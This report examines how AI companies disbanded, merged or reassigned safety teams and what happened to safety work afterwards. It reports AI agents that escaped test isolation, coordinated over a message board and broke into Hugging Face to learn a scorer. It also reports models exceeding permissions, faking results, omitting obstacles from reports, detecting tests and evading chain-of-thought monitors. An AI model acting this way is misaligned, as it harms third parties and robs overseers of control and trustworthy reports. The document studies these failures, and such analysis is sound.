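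Five of the twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024, and Izmailov probably had too. That would make half, which is consistent with the estimate, but this is not an independent check because Goldman's list of departures includes the same five.

Kokotajlo described the departures as "just people sort of individually giving up". He said he could not speak for everyone, but he thought many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. Brundage, who left two months later, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, which supports this part of Kokotajlo's account.

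Even Kokotajlo, who was very critical of OpenAI, said some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. His estimate therefore suggests that in the summer of 2024, resignations were reducing OpenAI's AGI safety staff more than transfers to product work were. It is weaker evidence about later years.

### Reassigned, or hired by a rival

A company that reassigns safety staff keeps their knowledge but may lose their safety work. It loses both if a rival hires them, though they may continue the same research there. An article about a "safety exodus" may not separate reassignments from departures to rivals, so it matters which was more common.

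Staff appear to have been reassigned more often than they left for rivals. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all moved groups of people when they broke up teams, and Google apparently did the same. No team in the table is known to have left together for a rival. Six people named here went from safety work at OpenAI to Anthropic: Leike, Kirchner, Burns, Izmailov, the co-founder John Schulman and Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. OpenAI reassigned about as many people when it closed Mission Alignment.

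Moves to rivals are more common among named researchers. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a 2023 OpenAI paper, had twelve authors. Four of them worked at Anthropic at some point after leaving OpenAI, and only Bowen Baker and Leo Gao probably stayed in safety research at OpenAI beyond August 2024. Most reassigned staff were never publicly named, so the known cases exaggerate how often rivals hired safety staff.

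When OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included five senior employees who were not on the board. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, still had the same or similar roles at OpenAI. Of the other three, Madry had moved to reasoning research, and Schulman and Weng had joined Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab.

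"Hired away" also suggests that the rival caused the departure, which is often uncertain. Leike resigned after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, and Burns joined Anthropic at least three months after leaving. Schulman's departure fits the description better. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2025), he said he had decided to go to Anthropic because he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. About six months later he left for Murati's company, which had not yet announced a clear product direction. His destination would therefore count as safety work elsewhere in late 2024 but as other or unknown in early 2025.

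Vallone's move is the most recent of the six. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reports that she left OpenAI to work under Leike at Anthropic, and says Anthropic continues to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI. But AI companies often hire from one another. Brandom also reports that OpenAI had just hired three top executives from Thinking Machines Lab. Weeks later, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Without a turnover rate for OpenAI's other researchers, it is hard to tell whether safety staff were unusually likely to leave.

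### The opposite movement at Anthropic

Anthropic moved staff in the other direction in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages of making a model more capable, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features during this period.

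The reassignment effort began in early April, as Fortune (2026) also notes, before Anthropic discovered the incidents it later disclosed, in which its models broke into real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside measures the company took after those incidents. Anthropic's security team had already decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model, Mythos, was an attractive target for well-funded attackers, and employees were using far more AI agents than the existing controls could handle.

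The engineers reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They also blocked outgoing network traffic from the company's computing clusters by default and tightened the isolated environments where models run. Anthropic required each team to meet strict conditions before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer. By the time the public learned of the reassignment, many of the 150 had probably gone back to product work.

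The 150 should not be counted as 150 new safety staff. Protecting a model's weights from theft may prevent serious misuse, but keeping Anthropic's service from crashing is reliability work and may have little to do with harm from AI. Anthropic, which supplied all of the figures, does not say how many people did each kind of work, how many researchers moved or whether anyone stayed permanently.

Anthropic's transfer of product engineers to security work shows that a company can move staff to protective work quickly when its leaders consider it urgent. Anthropic set conditions for the engineers' return, which gave managers a reason to finish the security work first. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced no date or condition for the return of the safety staff they moved. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside companies' test environments, where the incidents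 it disclosed in July took place.

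## Whether the safety work continued

When a company closes a safety team, it usually says the work will continue. Outsiders can check this against what the company publishes, how it tests its models and whether it delays or withholds any. OpenAI continued safety research after closing its Superalignment team, and in 2026 it delayed one model and withheld another. But testers complained in 2025 that they had too little time, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company.

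### Alignment research after Superalignment

Much of OpenAI's later alignment research concerns models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). In March 2025 the company published research on reading this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In a job advertisement titled *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a team in OpenAI's Alignment group says it was the first to show that such monitoring is practical. The team also says that its monitors run on OpenAI's largest training runs and that staff use the results to fix faults in the training.

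Another line of work trains a model to "confess" in a separate report when it has broken its instructions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives follow-up results and a preliminary comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* links the method to the company's earlier research on false answers, which found that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

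The table lists the main publications.

| Date | Subject | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Catching misbehaviour in the chain of thought | CoT Monitorability team, by its own account |
| September 2025 | Reducing "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its instructions | OpenAI with Apollo Research, an outside group |
| 2025 | Making a model's internal workings easier to follow | OpenAI; team unclear |
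| January 2026 | Confessions, follow-up results | Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar; team unclear |
| Early 2026 | CoT-Control, on whether models can control their chains of thought | OpenAI; team unclear |
| April 2026 | Tests of how well a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Guan, Wang, Baker and others |

CoT-Control found that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their chains of thought, which OpenAI considers good news for monitoring. A model that can't easily edit its reasoning is less able to hide a plan there.

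The later publications mostly fit the second part of Superalignment's plan, which was to search trained models for bad behaviour. The weak-to-strong paper belonged to the first part, on training models for tasks that people struggle to judge. Monitoring can catch a badly trained model, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to train models for those tasks.

Comparing the number of publications would be misleading, because Superalignment lasted ten months, whereas the later work covers about two years and comes from all over the company. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, says that the company has dedicated alignment and safety teams but that many other teams share the research. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the blog's launch, a member of the Alignment team wrote that on joining they had found more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal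 for OpenAI's main site. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from the blog publishing kinds of work that previously had no outlet.

The authors' names are better evidence of continuity. Manas Joglekar, who co-wrote the January post on confessions, also contributed to the weak-to-strong paper, though he may never have belonged to Superalignment. At least two of that paper's twelve authors, Joglekar and Bowen Baker, were therefore publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2026, rather than the one counted earlier. But two of the three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on monitoring, the area where the company had published most.

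### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a new reasoning model. They said the tests were less thorough and resources were short. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

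When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework. That doesn't settle the matter, because a company could take either a week or six months to run the tests and write the reports the framework describes.

A week of testing is about a twenty-sixth of six months, but quality could fall by much less than the time did, or by nearly as much. An automated test may take a few hours if the company uses enough computers. More computers won't shorten a laboratory experiment, and an expert who needs three weeks to find a model's weak points won't find them in three days. If staff start early on an unfinished version, the length of the final test understates the total testing time, though a short final test still leaves little time to check late changes.

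The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Preparedness team still existed at the time, although its head had just left. Having a named testing team evidently did not guarantee that testers had enough time.

No comparable figure for later models appears to be public. System cards show that OpenAI still tests for the dangers listed in its framework and publishes some unflattering results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi reviews the system card for two models released in November 2026 and quotes OpenAI's statement that both had at first become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. That makes good results harder to trust, even from longer tests.

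In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that the company's standard tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model while it wrote new tests. Running the old tests for another month would probably not have revealed those failures.

Outside testers provide a partial check. The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra strayed from safety rules more often in its tests than two earlier OpenAI models, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. By then OpenAI had been rolling out the model for 25 days. The institute may well have given the company its results earlier, but customers who adopted Astra during those 25 days could not have used them in their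 decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Copies of the models, called agents, worked on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. The agents managed to leave messages on a shared internal service, then used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

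METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but thought an automated scorer would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

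OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
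| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring research continued after Superalignment and could have helped here. The company already ran CoT monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates what its monitors could have done at the time, because the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were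 doing, so even an older monitor might have caught some of it.

Neither report names the disbanding of a team or the merger of safety and research as a cause. Their absence from METR's report is very weak evidence that they played no part, because METR was studying the agents, and OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside the scope of its work.

OpenAI comes closer to an organizational explanation, saying that weaknesses in how staff responded to and passed on early warnings contributed to the incident. It also says that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its safety and security categories and can require expertise from several teams. The company promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. That implies the old rules were not clear enough, although OpenAI was still reviewing how its working practices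 had affected the response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also describes significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

These weaknesses resemble the main danger of dividing a safety team's duties, which is that nobody puts the separate findings together. But the latest reorganizations are unlikely to have caused them, because the first warnings came in May and June, before the July merger and the reported end of the Preparedness team. If reorganization played a part, an earlier one is a more likely cause, such as OpenAI's decision by April 2025 to spread preparedness work over several teams, though there is no direct evidence for that either.

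As a remedy, OpenAI is "centralizing" its response to such incidents. Although this means a central procedure rather than a central team, the company evidently decided that shared responsibility needed a clearer owner. It decided this within weeks of reportedly dividing the Preparedness team's duties by subject.

### Two pauses and a withheld model

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It expected its new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20% on average.

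OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It also cited the hacking abilities of Astra, which took no part in the attack. OpenAI had already promised such a pause for models rated Critical, so it paused partly to keep that promise. The pause is still meaningful evidence, because the company could have rated the model lower or changed the rule first.

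OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the widely released version refuses advanced requests, such as writing code to exploit a security flaw. The rating therefore led to a delay and tighter limits, as the framework intends.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, the Associated Press reported, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Around the same time, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors in some ways but did not properly stay within the scope and permissions it was given. She said it also fell short in telling users what work it had done.

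This is the strongest case of restraint, because OpenAI had a finished model that it could have sold and chose not to. It withheld only the larger model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new products with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that customers could already buy.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It was the company's first public model rated High for speeding up AI research, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes, and was also rated Critical for hacking. According to the system card, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This sounds similar to one of Jain's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than the withheld model in this respect, but a comparison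 with GPT-6 Astra can't show whether it is.

The card also says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had made that monitoring a central part of its response to the Hugging Face attack. Zvi sees no plan to fix the problem and expects the monitors to lose most of their value where they are most needed. He accepts that for now they can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

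It is harder to tell who inside OpenAI can force such a decision. The Next Web noted that the company had not said who slowed Astra in August. Most of the people who publicly explained the decisions were senior research leaders or reported to them. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said OpenAI had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it was not confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop a model, but they don't show whether safety staff could stop one if those leaders disagreed.

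### Meta after 2023

Meta also kept publishing safety commitments after it split up its Responsible AI team. By February 2025, METR had listed Meta among the companies with a published policy on the safety of their most advanced models. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

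Neither fact is much evidence of how the split affected safety work, because new work on one danger can hide the end of older work on another. A policy on the most advanced models does not continue Responsible AI's work on bias and privacy, and Meta did not set up that team to stop models from escaping tests. It would be fairer to judge the split by whether Meta still checks its models for bias, and whether it publishes the results as openly as it once described Fairness Flow.

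### What else changed

None of this isolates the effect of disbanding a team. The attack is a much more likely reason for OpenAI's new caution than the reported end of the Preparedness team. A simple before-and-after comparison would still make ending the team look beneficial, because the company missed the warnings while the team existed and paused training after it had reportedly gone.

The models had also changed. A model from 2023 could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the absence of such attacks while Superalignment existed does not show that the team prevented them. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, which is not known to have disbanded a comparable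 team, also disclosed break-ins during its own tests.

Competition and hiring complicate the comparison further. Suppose a company has ten safety testers and releases two models a year, so each release gets five tester-years of work. It then disbands the team, moves everyone into research groups and hires two more testers, while competition pushes it to release eight models a year. Each release now gets only one and a half tester-years, a drop of 70%, even though the company has more testers than before. In this example the faster release schedule caused the entire drop, but an outsider who saw the tests get worse would probably blame the reorganization.

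To separate these causes, investigators would need to know how many people worked on each test, how long they had, what they warned about and who overruled them. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. That access would help explain why a model misbehaved, but the researchers would also need the company's staffing records and internal messages to find out whether a reorganization made the failure more likely.

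## Independent or embedded safety staff

Without better records, the argument about these reorganizations depends largely on general claims about where safety staff work best. Experience in other industries suggests that the companies are right that people close to the work are well placed to find problems early, but also that critics are right to want serious problems handled by someone who doesn't have to meet a launch date.

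### Five kinds of reason

The reasons for closing or moving a safety team fall into five kinds. One of these, the loss of a leader, comes mostly from outsiders, since OpenAI did not publicly cite it for either team in the table.

| Reason | Where it came up | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the product | Meta's Responsible AI; OpenAI's Superalignment | Staff still do safety work in the new group, see models earlier than before and change their design |
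| Speed and coordination | Microsoft's Ethics and Society; OpenAI's 2026 merger | Tests start earlier, and each release gets as much testing as before |
| Streamlining | OpenAI's Preparedness | Two teams were doing the same work, and the company removed the overlap without dropping tests |
| Loss of a leader | OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness | The company looked for a successor and had no plan to end the team before the leader resigned |
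| Routine change | OpenAI's Mission Alignment | The company reorganizes other small teams just as often, and the staff keep their duties |

Closeness and coordination are reasons based on where safety staff work best, so they bear directly on the argument about independence. The other reasons don't, because a company that is cutting costs or has just lost a team's leader may still believe that a separate team works better.

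Coordination is especially hard to judge from outside, because an earlier launch can result from either fewer delays between teams or less testing. Companies could resolve much of this doubt with little effort by publishing, six months after a move, how many of the transferred staff still did safety work and how much time they had to test each release.

### The case for embedding

A safety team that arrives at the end of development can still find problems, but by then the company has made many of the decisions that shaped the model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. For example, the data researchers are considering for training a new model might include detailed papers on making viruses more dangerous. A safety researcher at the planning meeting can suggest leaving those papers out. If she first sees the model after training, she has to rely on teaching it to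 refuse questions about them, and some users will find ways around the refusals.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The staff reported good experiences when product teams consulted them while still working out an idea. But product teams often came to them after training the model, when any major change would mean a scramble before the launch.

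Embedded staff may also have fewer of their recommendations ignored. A separate team usually depends on someone else to carry out its recommendations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said the organization had not implemented at least one of their recommendations. An embedded researcher can often avoid this problem by writing the fix herself.

A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing all its products, so each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and denied having noticed a fairness problem close to a launch or after one, though academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right about the limits of a small team, but the criticism suggests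 that leaving product teams to check themselves is risky.

Supporters of independence can fairly reply that safety staff don't need a new boss to get early access. A company can invite a separate team to planning meetings and give it unfinished models to test. Google's reviewers, for example, belonged to a central team and held office hours long before a launch. The benefits of working closely with product teams are therefore a clearer reason to include safety staff in planning than to change who decides their pay.

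Inviting a separate safety team to meetings may not be enough, though, because people who share an office and a chat channel with the researchers also hear about plans that nobody thought to put on an agenda. A separate team can't ask about those plans if it hasn't heard of them.

### The case for independence

The main worry about embedding safety staff is that the managers who have to ship a product also control the careers of the people who might delay it. A tester might want two more weeks to investigate a strange result, but her manager, who writes her performance review, will miss a target if he agrees. Even if he never threatens her, she will probably learn to raise fewer problems when colleagues who raise fewer are promoted first.

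*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found a milder version of this pressure in interviews with 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organizations. Staff inside product teams often had to describe their work in terms of the usual business measures, such as clicks, new users and the number of customers who leave, even though preventing a harmful launch may improve none of these.

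Embedding can also leave nobody in charge of the whole problem. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that a new concern about fairness prompted the question "Whose job is this?" As with the invented Model Risk team, several specialists may each notice a small weakness while nobody is responsible for considering the weaknesses together.

Embedded staff may have less power to delay a release. A separate head of safety can take an objection to the chief executive, whereas an embedded researcher has to persuade her manager or bypass him. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", because the company's process did not provide for such objections. Another left his job partly because he expected to become the whistleblower, with no protection, if something went wrong near a launch.

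Defenders of embedding can answer that most of the teams these companies closed had little power. Meta's Responsible AI team and Microsoft's Ethics and Society team were separate from the product groups, which could decline their advice. It may also matter less who employs the testers if an independent board committee makes the final decision.

This reply is more convincing about the past than about how a company should organize its safety work. If testers learn to soften their reports, an independent committee will approve a dangerous model in good faith.

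### A worked example

The share of problems a company averts is the probability that its safety staff find a problem in time, multiplied by the probability that the company then acts on it. Advocates of embedding safety staff mainly expect it to raise the first probability, while advocates of independence mainly expect it to raise the second.

The numbers below are invented.

| Arrangement | *p* | *q* | Share averted |
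|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team with real authority | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Embedded staff | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Separate team that can only advise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Out of 100 problems, the independent team finds 50 and averts 40, while the embedded staff find 80 and avert 32. The embedded staff would avert more than the independent team if the company acted on more than half of what they find, rather than 40%, or if it acted on less than 64% of what the independent team finds, rather than 80%.

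Even if embedded staff found every problem, at a *q* of 0.4 they would only match the independent team. With these numbers, a company that wants to embed its safety staff should worry more about whether anyone listens to them than about how early they see the model.

The advisory team does worst, and several of the teams that companies disbanded may have resembled it most. If so, moving their staff into product groups could have averted more problems than leaving them where they were, as long as they kept doing safety work. Giving the separate team real authority would have been better still in this example, but none of the companies is known to have done that.

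The simple version omits two things, the first of which is that *p* affects *q*. A change that takes a day at the planning stage may take two months after training, so a manager is more likely to accept an early warning. This is probably the best argument for embedding, because it suggests 0.4 is too low.

A company may also act readily on small problems and resist large ones. Suppose that 90 of the 100 problems need only a small fix and the other 10 would delay the launch. The independent team finds half of each kind and gets action on 36 small problems and 4 serious ones. The embedded staff find 72 small problems and 8 serious ones, and get action on 45 and 2. They avert 47 problems in total, compared with the independent team's 40, but only half as many serious ones. The total may matter most for bias in a minor feature, but a company should care far more about the serious cases when the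 risk involves biological weapons.

Nobody appears to have measured *p* or *q* at an AI company. The example also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which an independent team with a strong veto might raise more often.

### Evidence from responsible AI staff

The interview studies suggest that both numbers were low for many separate teams. Ali and colleagues' interviewees found most of the product staff they dealt with friendly. But product managers controlled each project's time and money, and the ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

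Some teams were also almost unknown within their own companies, and product managers can't consult a team they don't know about. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company, though the sample is tiny.

Moving safety staff closer to a product may make them less effective at first, even if it helps later, because reorganization disrupts their work. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had three different bosses in three months, and that he couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics staff had so little formal authority that they depended on people they knew in other teams, and each reorganization broke some of those connections.

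Rakova and colleagues' interviewees mentioned both internal review boards and specialists inside product groups among the newer practices that helped. Most interviewees hoped that companies would eventually require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature.

At a workshop on the early results, several groups of participants went further and wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would be far stronger than anything in OpenAI's rules, but the company could not reverse a mistaken one. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their views are a poor guide to how product managers would react.

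These findings apply best to teams like those at Meta, Microsoft and Twitter, which dealt with bias and other harms in ordinary products, and less well to teams that test for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's testers work under published rules that tie a model's release to their results, and few of the interviewees had such rules. Rakova and colleagues interviewed the 26 people in late 2019, when 14 of them worked alone and 11 were volunteers, so few could have compared a well-funded independent team with a well-funded embedded one.

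### Spaceflight, banking and software security

The best-known case for independence is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. According to NASA, debris had hit the front edge of the left wing during the launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. In the terms of the worked example, the engineers had noticed a possible problem, and the bigger failure was in *q*.

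The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* include a new Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick of the aviation news site FlightGlobal quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as explaining that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

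The board treated independence as only part of the solution. It also told NASA to reorganize the office that was supposed to integrate all the parts of the shuttle program, keep the flight schedule within its resources, and train managers for emergencies with many unknowns. Warwick reports that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. An independent authority with too few engineers would also have missed problems.

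The principle applies well to AI, where whoever can exempt a model from a safety rule should not also be responsible for its release date. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to a waiver is the chief executive's power to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and he is also responsible for the company's products and revenue. By the Columbia board's standard, someone else should hold that power, whether the testers work inside or outside the research group.

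The details of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations apply less well to AI companies. Engineers can work out how hard a piece of foam must hit a wing to damage it, and the board wanted NASA to set thresholds for such damage. The Future of Life Institute found that AI companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and an authority can do little to enforce an undefined standard. The board also said that its report did not provide "a detailed organizational prescription". It investigated one accident in one program and did not compare embedded engineers with independent ones.

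Banks often use a "three lines" model. Traders and lenders manage the risks they take, a separate risk department sets limits and challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. An AI company could copy this by having embedded staff look for problems every day, a separate safety department set limits and repeat the most important tests, and auditors examine the whole process. Under this model, moving a whole safety department into research risks leaving nobody to set limits and challenge decisions from outside.

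The three lines have an advantage at banks, which can compare many of their risk estimates with actual losses, often daily. An AI company can't check its estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even at banks, the three lines don't guarantee safety. Banks had risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still suffered disastrous losses.

Software security is the best precedent for embedding. Many companies train a developer in each team as a "security champion", who looks for flaws as colleagues write the code. A central security team provides rules and tools and handles the harder cases. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw security and privacy as good examples to follow, and some contrasted those fields' formal checks with the looser process for ethics. But Ali and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that even in these older fields,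 the work depends on individual champions inside software teams.

Research on privacy also supports a mixture of central and embedded staff, with the central part strong enough to set the direction. Rakova and colleagues summarize a study by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended a leading privacy professional able to work across the company, more expertise inside each business unit, and regular attention from the board.

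Champions work best where people agree on what counts as a flaw. Few developers would dispute that a program is flawed if it lets a stranger read private messages. People agree less about fairness. When ethics staff recommended a tool for measuring it, some engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and often nobody had a clear answer. Embedding should therefore work better for familiar dangers with an agreed test than for new ones, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. An independent team would also find the new dangers difficult, but it would have less reason to settle for the most convenient answer.

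### Hybrids and current rules

A company can embed safety staff in other teams without giving those teams control over their careers. For example, a tester might sit with the training team and attend its meetings, while the head of safety hires her, promotes her and decides whether her work is thorough enough. However, the head of safety and the training team's manager may give her conflicting instructions, and colleagues may tell her less if they know she reports to someone else.

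The hybrid could still do better than either arrangement alone. Suppose that embedded staff find 80% of problems and pass on three-quarters of them to an independent safety officer, who gets the company to act on 80% of those. The hybrid would then avert 48% of problems (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8), compared with 40% for the independent team and 32% for the embedded staff. The advantage disappears if colleagues hide so much from the testers that fewer than about 63% of the problems found are passed on.

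A rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) resembles the second half of this hybrid. The company must have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy also included such an officer.

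Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts write a report on the risks of its models. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

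The policy partly protects against a weak or compromised officer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Staff can report a breach of the policy to an executive who does not work under the officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

But the policy doesn't say whose decision stands if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or bar the officer from research or product work. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, an appointment that would not have met the Columbia board's standard of independence. The policy also doesn't require a separate safety team, so Anthropic could embed all its safety staff in product and research groups without breaking it.

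The officer can also enforce only the commitments in the policy. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is under control. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

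The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on independence. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes one accepted way of dividing responsibility for the most serious risks, which closely resembles the banks' three lines. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. An executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors the safety work. A board committee or similar body oversees both, and someone else provides assurance, for example through internal audit.

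The code calls for a separate executive to handle monitoring, but it doesn't require every tester to be in a separate team. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Glaese could not fill the monitoring role because she is responsible for research as well as safety, so OpenAI would have to give it to another executive or show that it meets the requirement some other way. Meta declined to sign the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and follow it. The law does not require a separate safety team. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A company that promised a separate team in its framework would therefore have to justify removing that promise. OpenAI removed the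 Preparedness team from its rules in April 2025, before the law took effect.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who moves into a research department and keeps those duties should stay covered. One who moves to work on a coding assistant may lose this protection, although other whistleblower laws may still apply.

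GovAI says that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the AI Act, which may explain why these laws require so little. If the leading companies never promised to keep separate safety teams, lawmakers who started from those frameworks had no such promise to copy.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades nine companies on governance more broadly. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and failed the other four. The grade covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers, but does not separately measure whether safety staff report to someone outside research. Another part of the index covers independent oversight and who is responsible for each risk. The institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit, and xAI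 to build a substantial safety team. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a month before OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, so OpenAI's C does not reflect that change.
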